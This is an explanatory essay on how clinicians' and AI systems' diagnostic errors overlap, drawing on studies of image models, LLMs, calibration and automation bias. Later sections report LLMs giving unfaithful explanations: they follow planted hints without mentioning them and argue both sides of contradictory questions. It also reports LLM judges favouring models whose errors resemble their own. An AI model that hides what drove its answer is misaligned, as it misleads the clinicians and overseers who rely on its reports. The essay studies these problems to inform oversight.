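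### How often will both be wrong?

Suppose a clinician is wrong on a share *p*₁ of cases and a machine on a share *p*₂. The chance that both are wrong on the same case is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when an error by one gives no information about whether the other is also wrong, and it rises towards 1 as more of their errors fall on the same cases.

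Take a clinician who is wrong on 10% of cases and a machine that is wrong on 8%. If their errors are unrelated, the second term disappears, and both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of cases. If *ρ* is 0.5, the square root is about 0.081, half of that is 0.041, and both are wrong on about 4.9% of cases. In 1,000 cases, this gives:

| | Unrelated errors (*ρ* = 0) | Correlated errors (*ρ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
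| Both right | 828 | 869 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 92 | 51 |
| Only the machine wrong | 72 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 49 |

The machine is 92% accurate in both columns, but of the 100 cases the clinician gets wrong, it gets 92 right in the first column and only 51 in the second.

Two judges can share errors even if they work in different ways, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and each judge is wrong on 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the rest. Each is then wrong on 10% of cases overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both will be wrong on about 3.3% of all cases, over three times the 1% expected if their errors were unrelated across all cases.

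This problem also occurs in software. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. Versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

### People and image models on everyday pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a score for error overlap called error consistency:

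*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. For the clinician and machine above, it is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836. In the correlated column, they agree on 869 + 49 = 918 of 1,000 cases, so *κ* = (0.918 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.5. In the first column, *κ* is 0.

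*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains a *κ* of 0.5 between two equally accurate judges as the score you would get if the second copied the first on half the cases, mistakes included, and judged the other half independently.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the score to people and sixteen neural networks. In one experiment, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as car or dog. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the shape counted as the right answer. *κ* averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was also 0.07 between a person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates. But *κ* between the two networks was 0.71, so they made much the same mistakes despite their different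 designs.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with 90 participants and newer models, found that people and models still made different errors. The gap was often narrower for models trained on 10 to 1,000 times as much data.

Some of these low scores are hard to interpret because *κ* cannot reach 1 when two judges differ in accuracy. In an experiment with silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and networks 54%. Even if a network with 54% accuracy had been wrong on every silhouette that people got wrong, *κ* could not have exceeded 0.56. The scores are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed the published results, they still found a gap between people and machines, but many of the reported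 differences between models could have been due to chance.

The gap is smaller for recent models. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average *κ* of 0.43 between two people over 17 sets of pictures, most of them distorted. Between the best unmodified models and people, *κ* was 0.28 to 0.31. Blurring the pictures before giving them to one of these models raised its *κ* with people from 0.28 to 0.37.

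That result fits the mammogram experiments, in which networks relied on fine detail that radiologists did not need. Blurring leaves the model with information closer to what a person takes in at a glance. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, and equal accuracy alone makes a higher *κ* possible. Wolff and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and *κ* is fundamental, because a machine more accurate than people must be using features that people do not use. Researchers who want a model of human vision look for a high *κ*, but a hospital choosing a second judge would prefer an accurate machine with a low *κ*.

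Participants in these experiments named everyday objects after a brief glance. Radiologists have years of training and can study an image for as long as their workload allows, so *κ* for medical images has to be measured on medical images.

### Radiologists and image models on cancers

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* provides the counts needed to calculate one. It covers 454 South Korean patients who had already had cancer in one breast and developed it in the other. The original radiologists had detected 243 of the new cancers on the mammogram, and an image model later detected 271:

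| | Model detected | Model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists detected | 205 | 38 |
| Radiologists missed | 66 | 145 |

If the misses had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on about 85 cancers instead of 145. *κ* is 0.54, which indicates slightly more overlap than in the worked example. Some of this overlap comes from cancers that no reader could have found, since clinicians detected many of the cancers missed on the mammogram with ultrasound or other scans. Every patient had cancer, so the counts don't measure false positives.

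The model detected 66 of the 211 cancers that the radiologists missed, or 31%. In the Dutch screening programme, second readers found 33% of the cancers that first readers had missed. These groups of women differ too much for a firm comparison, but the figures are not evidence that a radiologist shares fewer misses with a model than with another radiologist.

The cancers that only clinicians miss may differ in kind from those that only AI misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which a commercial image model had disagreed with at least one radiologist. The 15 that the model missed had a median size of 9 mm, and the 11 that a radiologist missed had a median size of 21 mm. The cancers that radiologists missed also contained calcifications more often, but that difference could have been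 due to chance. The study included few cancers, all chosen because of a disagreement, so it can only suggest where a model might help.

### Combining doctors with language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest comparison of doctors' and LLMs' diagnostic errors. It used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Each case described a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Doctors, more than half of them residents, had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five LLMs (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

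Software then combined the answers. It first matched each diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. It then scored each diagnosis:

score = sum of (judge's weight / rank the judge gave the diagnosis)

The researchers set the weights using accuracy on a fifth of the cases and tested the combinations on the rest. Each LLM had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had answered only a few cases.

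Suppose the breathless woman has heart failure, and three judges with equal weights assess her. A doctor lists heart failure and then an asthma attack. One LLM lists pneumonia and then heart failure, and another lists a blood clot in the lung and then heart failure. Heart failure scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, while pneumonia and the blood clot score 1 each and the asthma attack scores ½. Heart failure wins, although only one judge put it first. The method works when several judges list the right diagnosis and their wrong diagnoses differ.

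Four of the five LLMs outperformed the average physician, but adding a single physician's answer improved the results of all five. Adding an LLM's answer also improved the results of individual physicians and, in nearly every comparison, groups of physicians. Adding one of the two best LLMs to a group helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest LLM, which did worse than the average physician, usually helped a little.

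Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to differences in errors. Depending on the LLM, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. Physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the LLMs listed it in 31% to 51% of those. (This comparison favours the LLMs, because they always gave five diagnoses and a physician could give just one.)

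The LLMs' and physicians' errors differed but were correlated. The published percentages imply that the LLM with the fewest misses and an individual physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with about 17% if their errors had been unrelated. This difference corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.3, and the value is nearly the same for the LLM with the most misses.

When a physician and an LLM were both wrong, though, they often gave different wrong answers. LLMs agreed with one another on the top diagnosis more than they agreed with physicians, especially when both members of a pair were wrong. *κ* does not capture this because it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Someone checking two diagnoses can notice a problem if they differ, but matching wrong answers look like confirmation.

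The gains may be smaller in a hospital. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value and may have left out very difficult and very ordinary ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit. The cases contained no images, and the study measured diagnostic accuracy, not patient outcomes. Some of the researchers also have financial interests in the platform.

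The models date from 2024 or earlier. Adding physicians helped the best LLM least, so physicians might help a stronger model from 2026 even less. Whether they would still help depends on which cases the newer model gets wrong, which we can't tell from its average accuracy.

### Do different AI models share errors?

A second AI model could check the first more cheaply than a clinician could, but it can catch only errors it does not make itself.

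Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often LLMs choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 LLMs answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, 349 LLMs answered mostly ten-option questions, and the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

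Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option may be tempting to any reader, and if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will be marked wrong for choosing the same correct answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Its modified *κ* measures agreement by how much probability two models give to the same option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Among 130 LLMs, the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even in comparisons only between models from different developers. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main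 cause.

Goel and colleagues also tested LLMs as judges of other models' answers, without giving them an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One reason, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

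There is less evidence from medicine. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 7,010 mistakes from medical conversations and tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would repeat them. The models repeated 3,390 (48%). The rate was 74% for mistakes about patient safety and urgency but only 3% for lifestyle advice. Medical experts validated only 215 of the repeated mistakes, so these rates are rough. Still, a model that repeats mistakes about urgency would be a poor check on the errors that matter most.

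A second model can still be useful when its errors overlap with the first one's. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, the five LLMs combined listed the correct diagnosis among their top five more often than any one of them did alone. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges, and using models from different companies does not fully remove the overlap. Hospitals considering a second model as a check would need to know how often it catches the first one's errors on medical cases.

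### Measuring overlap in one hospital

Error overlap depends on the task, the patients and the version of the model, so a figure from online cases or another country's mammograms may not apply to a particular hospital. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure its own overlap before adopting an LLM. Clinicians would record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the LLM's output, the LLM would process the same information, and reviewers would compare both with a reference answer. Each case would fall into one of four groups, as in the table of 1,000 cases above. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published these four counts for unaided clinicians and an LLM on a hospital's own cases.

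In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The actual overlap is about twice that, although the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is only 0.1. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation can multiply the number of shared errors.

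Because errors are rare, the audit also needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from unrelated errors, and treating the result as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that limit. With the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts review 20,000 cases, let alone repeat the work whenever the developer updates the model. A smaller audit could still reveal a large overlap, or show that shared errors are concentrated in one group of patients.

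The overlap can also change when clinicians and AI systems see each other's work. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which an LLM answered either before or after the clinician. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the LLM gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% when it answered first. An LLM that sees the clinician's opinion first may therefore add little, even if it would have made quite different errors on its own.

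### Would a clinician recognise the machine's error?

A clinician who reviews an AI system's output has to decide whether it is right, which no physician had to do in the study by Zöller and colleagues because software combined the answers. When the clinician and the system disagree, the clinician knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

In the earlier example with unrelated errors, the clinician and machine disagree about whether the diagnosis is right in 164 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician is wrong in 92 of those. A clinician who never changes their mind makes 100 errors. One who always defers to the machine makes 80, and one who tosses a coin at each disagreement makes about 90. A clinician who recognises the right answer at every disagreement makes only the 8 errors that the machine also makes. With correlated errors, even that clinician makes 49. Comparing the two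 answers therefore can't remove the errors they share, and how many of the others it removes depends on how often the clinician recognises the right answer.

Cancers can be hard to recognize even when they are visible on a mammogram. Van Winkel and colleagues asked fourteen radiologists to read the 26 disputed mammograms again. The radiologists rated the 11 cancers that the model had flagged and another radiologist had missed as very likely malignant in only 50 of 154 readings (32%). They did not see the model's marks, which might have changed some ratings. But a radiologist who checks a correct warning and sees nothing suspicious could reasonably dismiss it as a false positive.

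Combining clinicians and machines is promising because they make different errors, but a clinician who would have been right alone may accept the machine's mistake. Only trials that show clinicians the machine's output can measure how often they keep the right answer and reject the wrong one.

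## Can a machine's explanation or stated confidence reveal its errors?

Clinicians check one another partly by asking for reasons and listening for hesitation. Many AI systems also produce explanations and confidence levels. These can help a reviewer only if the explanation reflects how the system produced the output and the confidence tends to be lower when the output is wrong.

### Heat maps

An image model gives a score without reasons, so developers often add a heat map of the regions that most influenced the score. Grad-CAM is one of the most common methods in dermatology, according to a survey cited in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

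Grad-CAM uses the features in a late layer of a convolutional network. Each feature has a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly it appears in each part of the image. Software calculates how much the model's total *z* would rise if the feature were slightly stronger, and uses the average as the feature's weight, *w*. For each square of the grid, it then calculates

heat = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

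where *A*₁ is the strength of the first feature in that square, *A*₂ the strength of the second, and so on. Suppose a hazy texture has a strength of 3 over the pale patch on the breathless woman's X-ray, and a weight of 0.4. The heat there is 1.2. If a feature that responds to the side marker has a strength of 5 in the corner and a weight of 0.1, the heat in the corner is 0.5. The software stretches the grid over the X-ray, with the patch in a bright colour and the corner in a fainter one.

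The map shows which regions raised the network's pneumonia score, but not which feature of those regions raised it. The patch would be equally bright if the network had responded to the haze of pneumonia, a tube lying over the lung, or the sharpness of a particular scanner's images. Grad-CAM also discards negative totals, so the map leaves out regions that lowered the score. The map also doesn't show how the score would change if a bright region looked different. To learn that, DeGrave and colleagues had to swap the side markers that their heat maps had highlighted.

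*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in LIME and SHAP, two other methods that estimate how much each input influenced a prediction. Neither method shows what association the model learned, and both can make the model seem to reason like a person.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether a heat map that highlights something irrelevant warns clinicians that the AI may be wrong. According to Michigan Engineering, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed real cases of respiratory failure with chest X-rays. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned half the clinicians to see an explanation with each rating and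 deliberately biased some of the models.

The standard model with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023). The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. Some of the biased models' explanations highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports. The clinicians may not have recognised what the highlighting meant, because ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray and a highlighted bone can look like highlighted lung.

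Other trials also give little support to heat maps as a check. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Seeing an AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how various kinds of explanation affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

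### Does an LLM's written reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

An LLM can explain its output in sentences, which seem more like a colleague's answer than a coloured patch does. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still be medically sensible. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares the problem to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well on exams but will fail when the diagnosis depends on a subtle sign on a heart tracing.

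Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking the model a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes, they know the hint caused the change, and they can check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues took 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when option B was wrong.

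| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The models made few mistakes without the hint, so the hint must have caused most of these errors. ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's explanations usually showed no sign of it.

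The hint was unusually strong, and a model might reasonably treat it as information from someone who knows the answer, though a faithful explanation would still mention it. The researchers used software to search for mentions of the hint, which could have missed indirect ones. A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the researchers first showed the models three worked examples that all had the right answer in position B, the models wrongly chose B on only 1–2% of new questions. In Cortico's test of newer models, most also did not adopt a clinician's mistaken working diagnosis.

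In another test, Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to list their reasoning steps. They then went through the steps one at a time, deleting the information behind each from the question and running the model again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the models often did not rely on the steps they listed, but it is weaker evidence than the test with planted hints. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and an X-ray would probably make the same diagnosis without the fever, even though the fever was one of the reasons.

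Models that produce long intermediate reasoning before answering seem to explain their answers more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three such models substantially more faithful than ordinary LLMs, although that study used only one kind of hint. Another study it cites suggests that the intermediate text may be more faithful than the explanation in the final answer, which may be all a clinician sees.

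Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. A medical equivalent would be answering yes when asked whether drug A stays in the body longer than drug B, and yes again when asked whether B stays longer than A. The paper found that reasoning models did this less often but still did it. A clinician who asked only one of the questions would see a coherent argument and miss the contradiction.

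### Do LLM explanations help clinicians spot mistakes?

An unfaithful explanation might still help a clinician notice a wrong answer, for example by citing a symptom the patient doesn't have. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

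Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without an LLM and 7.2 points higher than the group given a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses do not support this well. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% when it came without it. They were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list of five (63–80%), so the reasoning looks protective only in comparison with the list.

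Some of the benefit came from GPT-4 itself, which was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and on 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. On cases where the format didn't change whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning gave no significant advantage. Radiologists were about as likely to follow a correct diagnosis when the reasoning was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%), which suggests that mistakes in the reasoning did little to make them doubt the diagnosis.

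Xu and colleagues' study, which DHInsights (2026) reports appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested people with different levels of expertise. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were melanoma. They saw an image model's prediction alone or with a heat map, similar images, or an explanation by a version of GPT-4. The LLM's text made people follow the prediction more, whether or not it was right:

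| Change in the public's accuracy | Prediction alone | With LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Image model right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Image model wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

The LLM was explaining the image model's prediction, so its text justified that prediction but did not show how the image model had reached it. When the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the LLM wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a recognised sign of melanoma.

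In a harder experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong predictions had little effect on their accuracy, with or without an explanation, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise. But without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images, so wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the LLM's explanation, but the difference between the two was not significant.

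A citation should be more useful than an explanation alone because it gives the clinician something outside the model to check, but checking it can still leave the clinician with a wrong answer and an apparent reason to believe it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing an LLM's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician and the LLM had disagreed, physicians who judged that at least one source supported the LLM's answer accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they found no such source. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they found a supporting source, compared with 92% when they didn't. Physicians who were already inclined to accept the advice may have judged its sources more generously, which could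 explain some of the difference.

### What does 90% confidence mean?

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose an LLM gives ten diagnoses and states 90% confidence in each. A well-calibrated model would get about nine right. If only six are right, the LLM is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten answers is a small sample, but a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

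Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence and calculate

ECE = sum of (share of answers in the group × |share right − average confidence|)

If the LLM also gives ten answers at 60% confidence and six are right, that group has no calibration error. The ECE for all twenty answers is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence helps to find its mistakes. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0, but a reviewer can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Confidence has to be lower on the wrong answers than on the right ones to help reviewers find mistakes or decide which cases to send to a clinician.

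In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they prompted the model again to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
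| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject: the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A doctor who had learned to trust a model's confidence about rashes could therefore be misled by its confidence about screening programmes.

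The smaller differences between models may not mean much. With 100 questions per specialty, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above 0. Boie and colleagues add that models may use the 0–100 scale differently. The study also tested the models on exam questions, and developers have since released newer models.

The probability that an LLM assigns to its answer token can be a better guide to whether the answer is correct than the confidence it states. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 2,487 US exam questions. All the models tended to be overconfident, but token probabilities predicted accuracy better than stated confidence did. Token probabilities are harder to use for a long treatment plan because no single token represents the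 answer.

Most readers see neither number. An LLM can word an answer confidently even when its underlying probabilities are uncertain, as *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out. (An image model's score needs checking too, since 0.73 means a 73% chance of pneumonia only if about 73% of similar patients with that score have it.)

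Confident wording affects people who cannot judge the content. In Xu and colleagues' study, LLM explanations made the public's confidence less closely related to their accuracy when the image model was wrong. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Different wording could help, since people in a 2024 study cited by Boie and colleagues relied less on an LLM's answers when it expressed uncertainty.

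### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have long known that people can be wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. As with a planted hint, the researchers knew about an influence that the explanations left out.

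Doctors' confidence can also be a poor guide to their accuracy. Among the primary care doctors in Xu and colleagues' study, the correlation between confidence and accuracy without AI was 0.08, too low to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.49 when they saw the LLM's explanations. The explanations may have helped them judge when to be confident, although they did not make the doctors more accurate than a prediction alone did. The doctors were assessing difficult photographs without a patient to examine, and doctors may judge their own accuracy better on familiar problems.

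People therefore give unfaithful explanations too, but a reviewer is better prepared for a colleague's than for a machine's. Doctors know that tiredness or a recent memorable case can sway a diagnosis, and can ask about either even if the colleague doesn't mention it. They have no similar experience to suggest that a side marker or a double space changed an AI system's output.

Machines are easier to test than doctors, however. Testers can delete the asthma from the breathless woman's notes and run the model again as many times as needed, whereas a doctor who knows about her asthma can't forget it and diagnose her again. Testers can also compare thousands of a model's confidence ratings with the right answers, far more ratings than any doctor is likely to provide. A clinician with one output and a few minutes can rarely run either test. They can check the facts in the explanation against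 the patient, which would expose an invented fever but not something that influenced the output and was left out of the explanation.

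## How well do clinicians catch a machine's errors?

Clinicians can rarely tell from an explanation or a confidence level which outputs are wrong, so they rely mostly on their own judgement when reviewing them. That judgement can correct errors or introduce new ones. If the breathless woman has heart failure, a doctor may correct an LLM's diagnosis of pneumonia, but could also change a correct diagnosis of heart failure to pneumonia.

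### A model of review

Suppose an AI system is wrong on a share *p* of its outputs. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. After review, the share of wrong outputs is

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

This is lower than *p* only when

*pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the errors (*d* = 0.5) and overturns 4% of the correct outputs (*f* = 0.04). In 1,000 outputs, this gives:

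| | AI wrong on 20% | AI wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 25 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 32 | 38 |
| Errors after review | 132 | 63 |

The same reviewer improves the first system's results and worsens the second's, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly change. Review breaks even when the system's error rate is *p* = *f* / (*d* + *f*), which is about 7.4% for this reviewer.

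The model counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. With the better system, review would still reduce harm if the errors it corrected were, on average, more than about 1.5 times as harmful as the errors it added. A reviewer who catches missed cancers but also causes some unnecessary scans could easily meet that condition.

The model also covers a clinician who ignores the machine and always keeps their own answer. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, this clinician would correct 90% of the machine's errors (*d* = 0.9) but also overturn 10% of its correct outputs (*f* = 0.1), which makes the results worse overall. Reviewers help only if they overturn a much larger share of wrong outputs than of right ones.

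### Wrong suggestions on scans

*d* and *f* also depend on how the machine's output influences the reviewer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

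| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they showed almost no ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. They were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests in a clinic.

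The last column of the table gives *d*, and *f* is 100% minus the figure in the middle column. Since 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, *p* is 30%. If the very experienced radiologists reviewed the suggestions, about 29% of ratings would be wrong, hardly better than the 30% with no review. With the inexperienced radiologists, about 38% would be wrong.

Those figures probably make review look worse than it is. Some of the overturned ratings may have been disputes between neighbouring categories, which matter less than a missed cancer. The table also compares different mammograms, some with right suggestions and some with wrong ones, so it does not show how many the radiologists would have rated correctly without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated and that the results don't carry over directly to practice. But a radiologist in a busy clinic may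 well have less time to question a suggestion than one in an experiment.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include an unaided comparison. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to protect against automation bias, though it did not fully protect the radiologists in the mammography study.

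A wrong AI suggestion can change where a radiologist looks and what they conclude. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. The readers also looked at those cases less. If a reviewer spends less time on an image because the AI cleared it, their reading is no longer a second opinion in the usual sense.

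Clinicians catch some machine errors more often. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, which implies a *d* of about 0.75 for this error. It may have helped that doctors learn to read heart tracings themselves and have worked with such software for decades. Even so, the wrong diagnosis led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clot prevention in 10% of cases.

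### Flawed advice from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects doctors from an LLM's mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

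Using the recommendations was optional. About 70% of the participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

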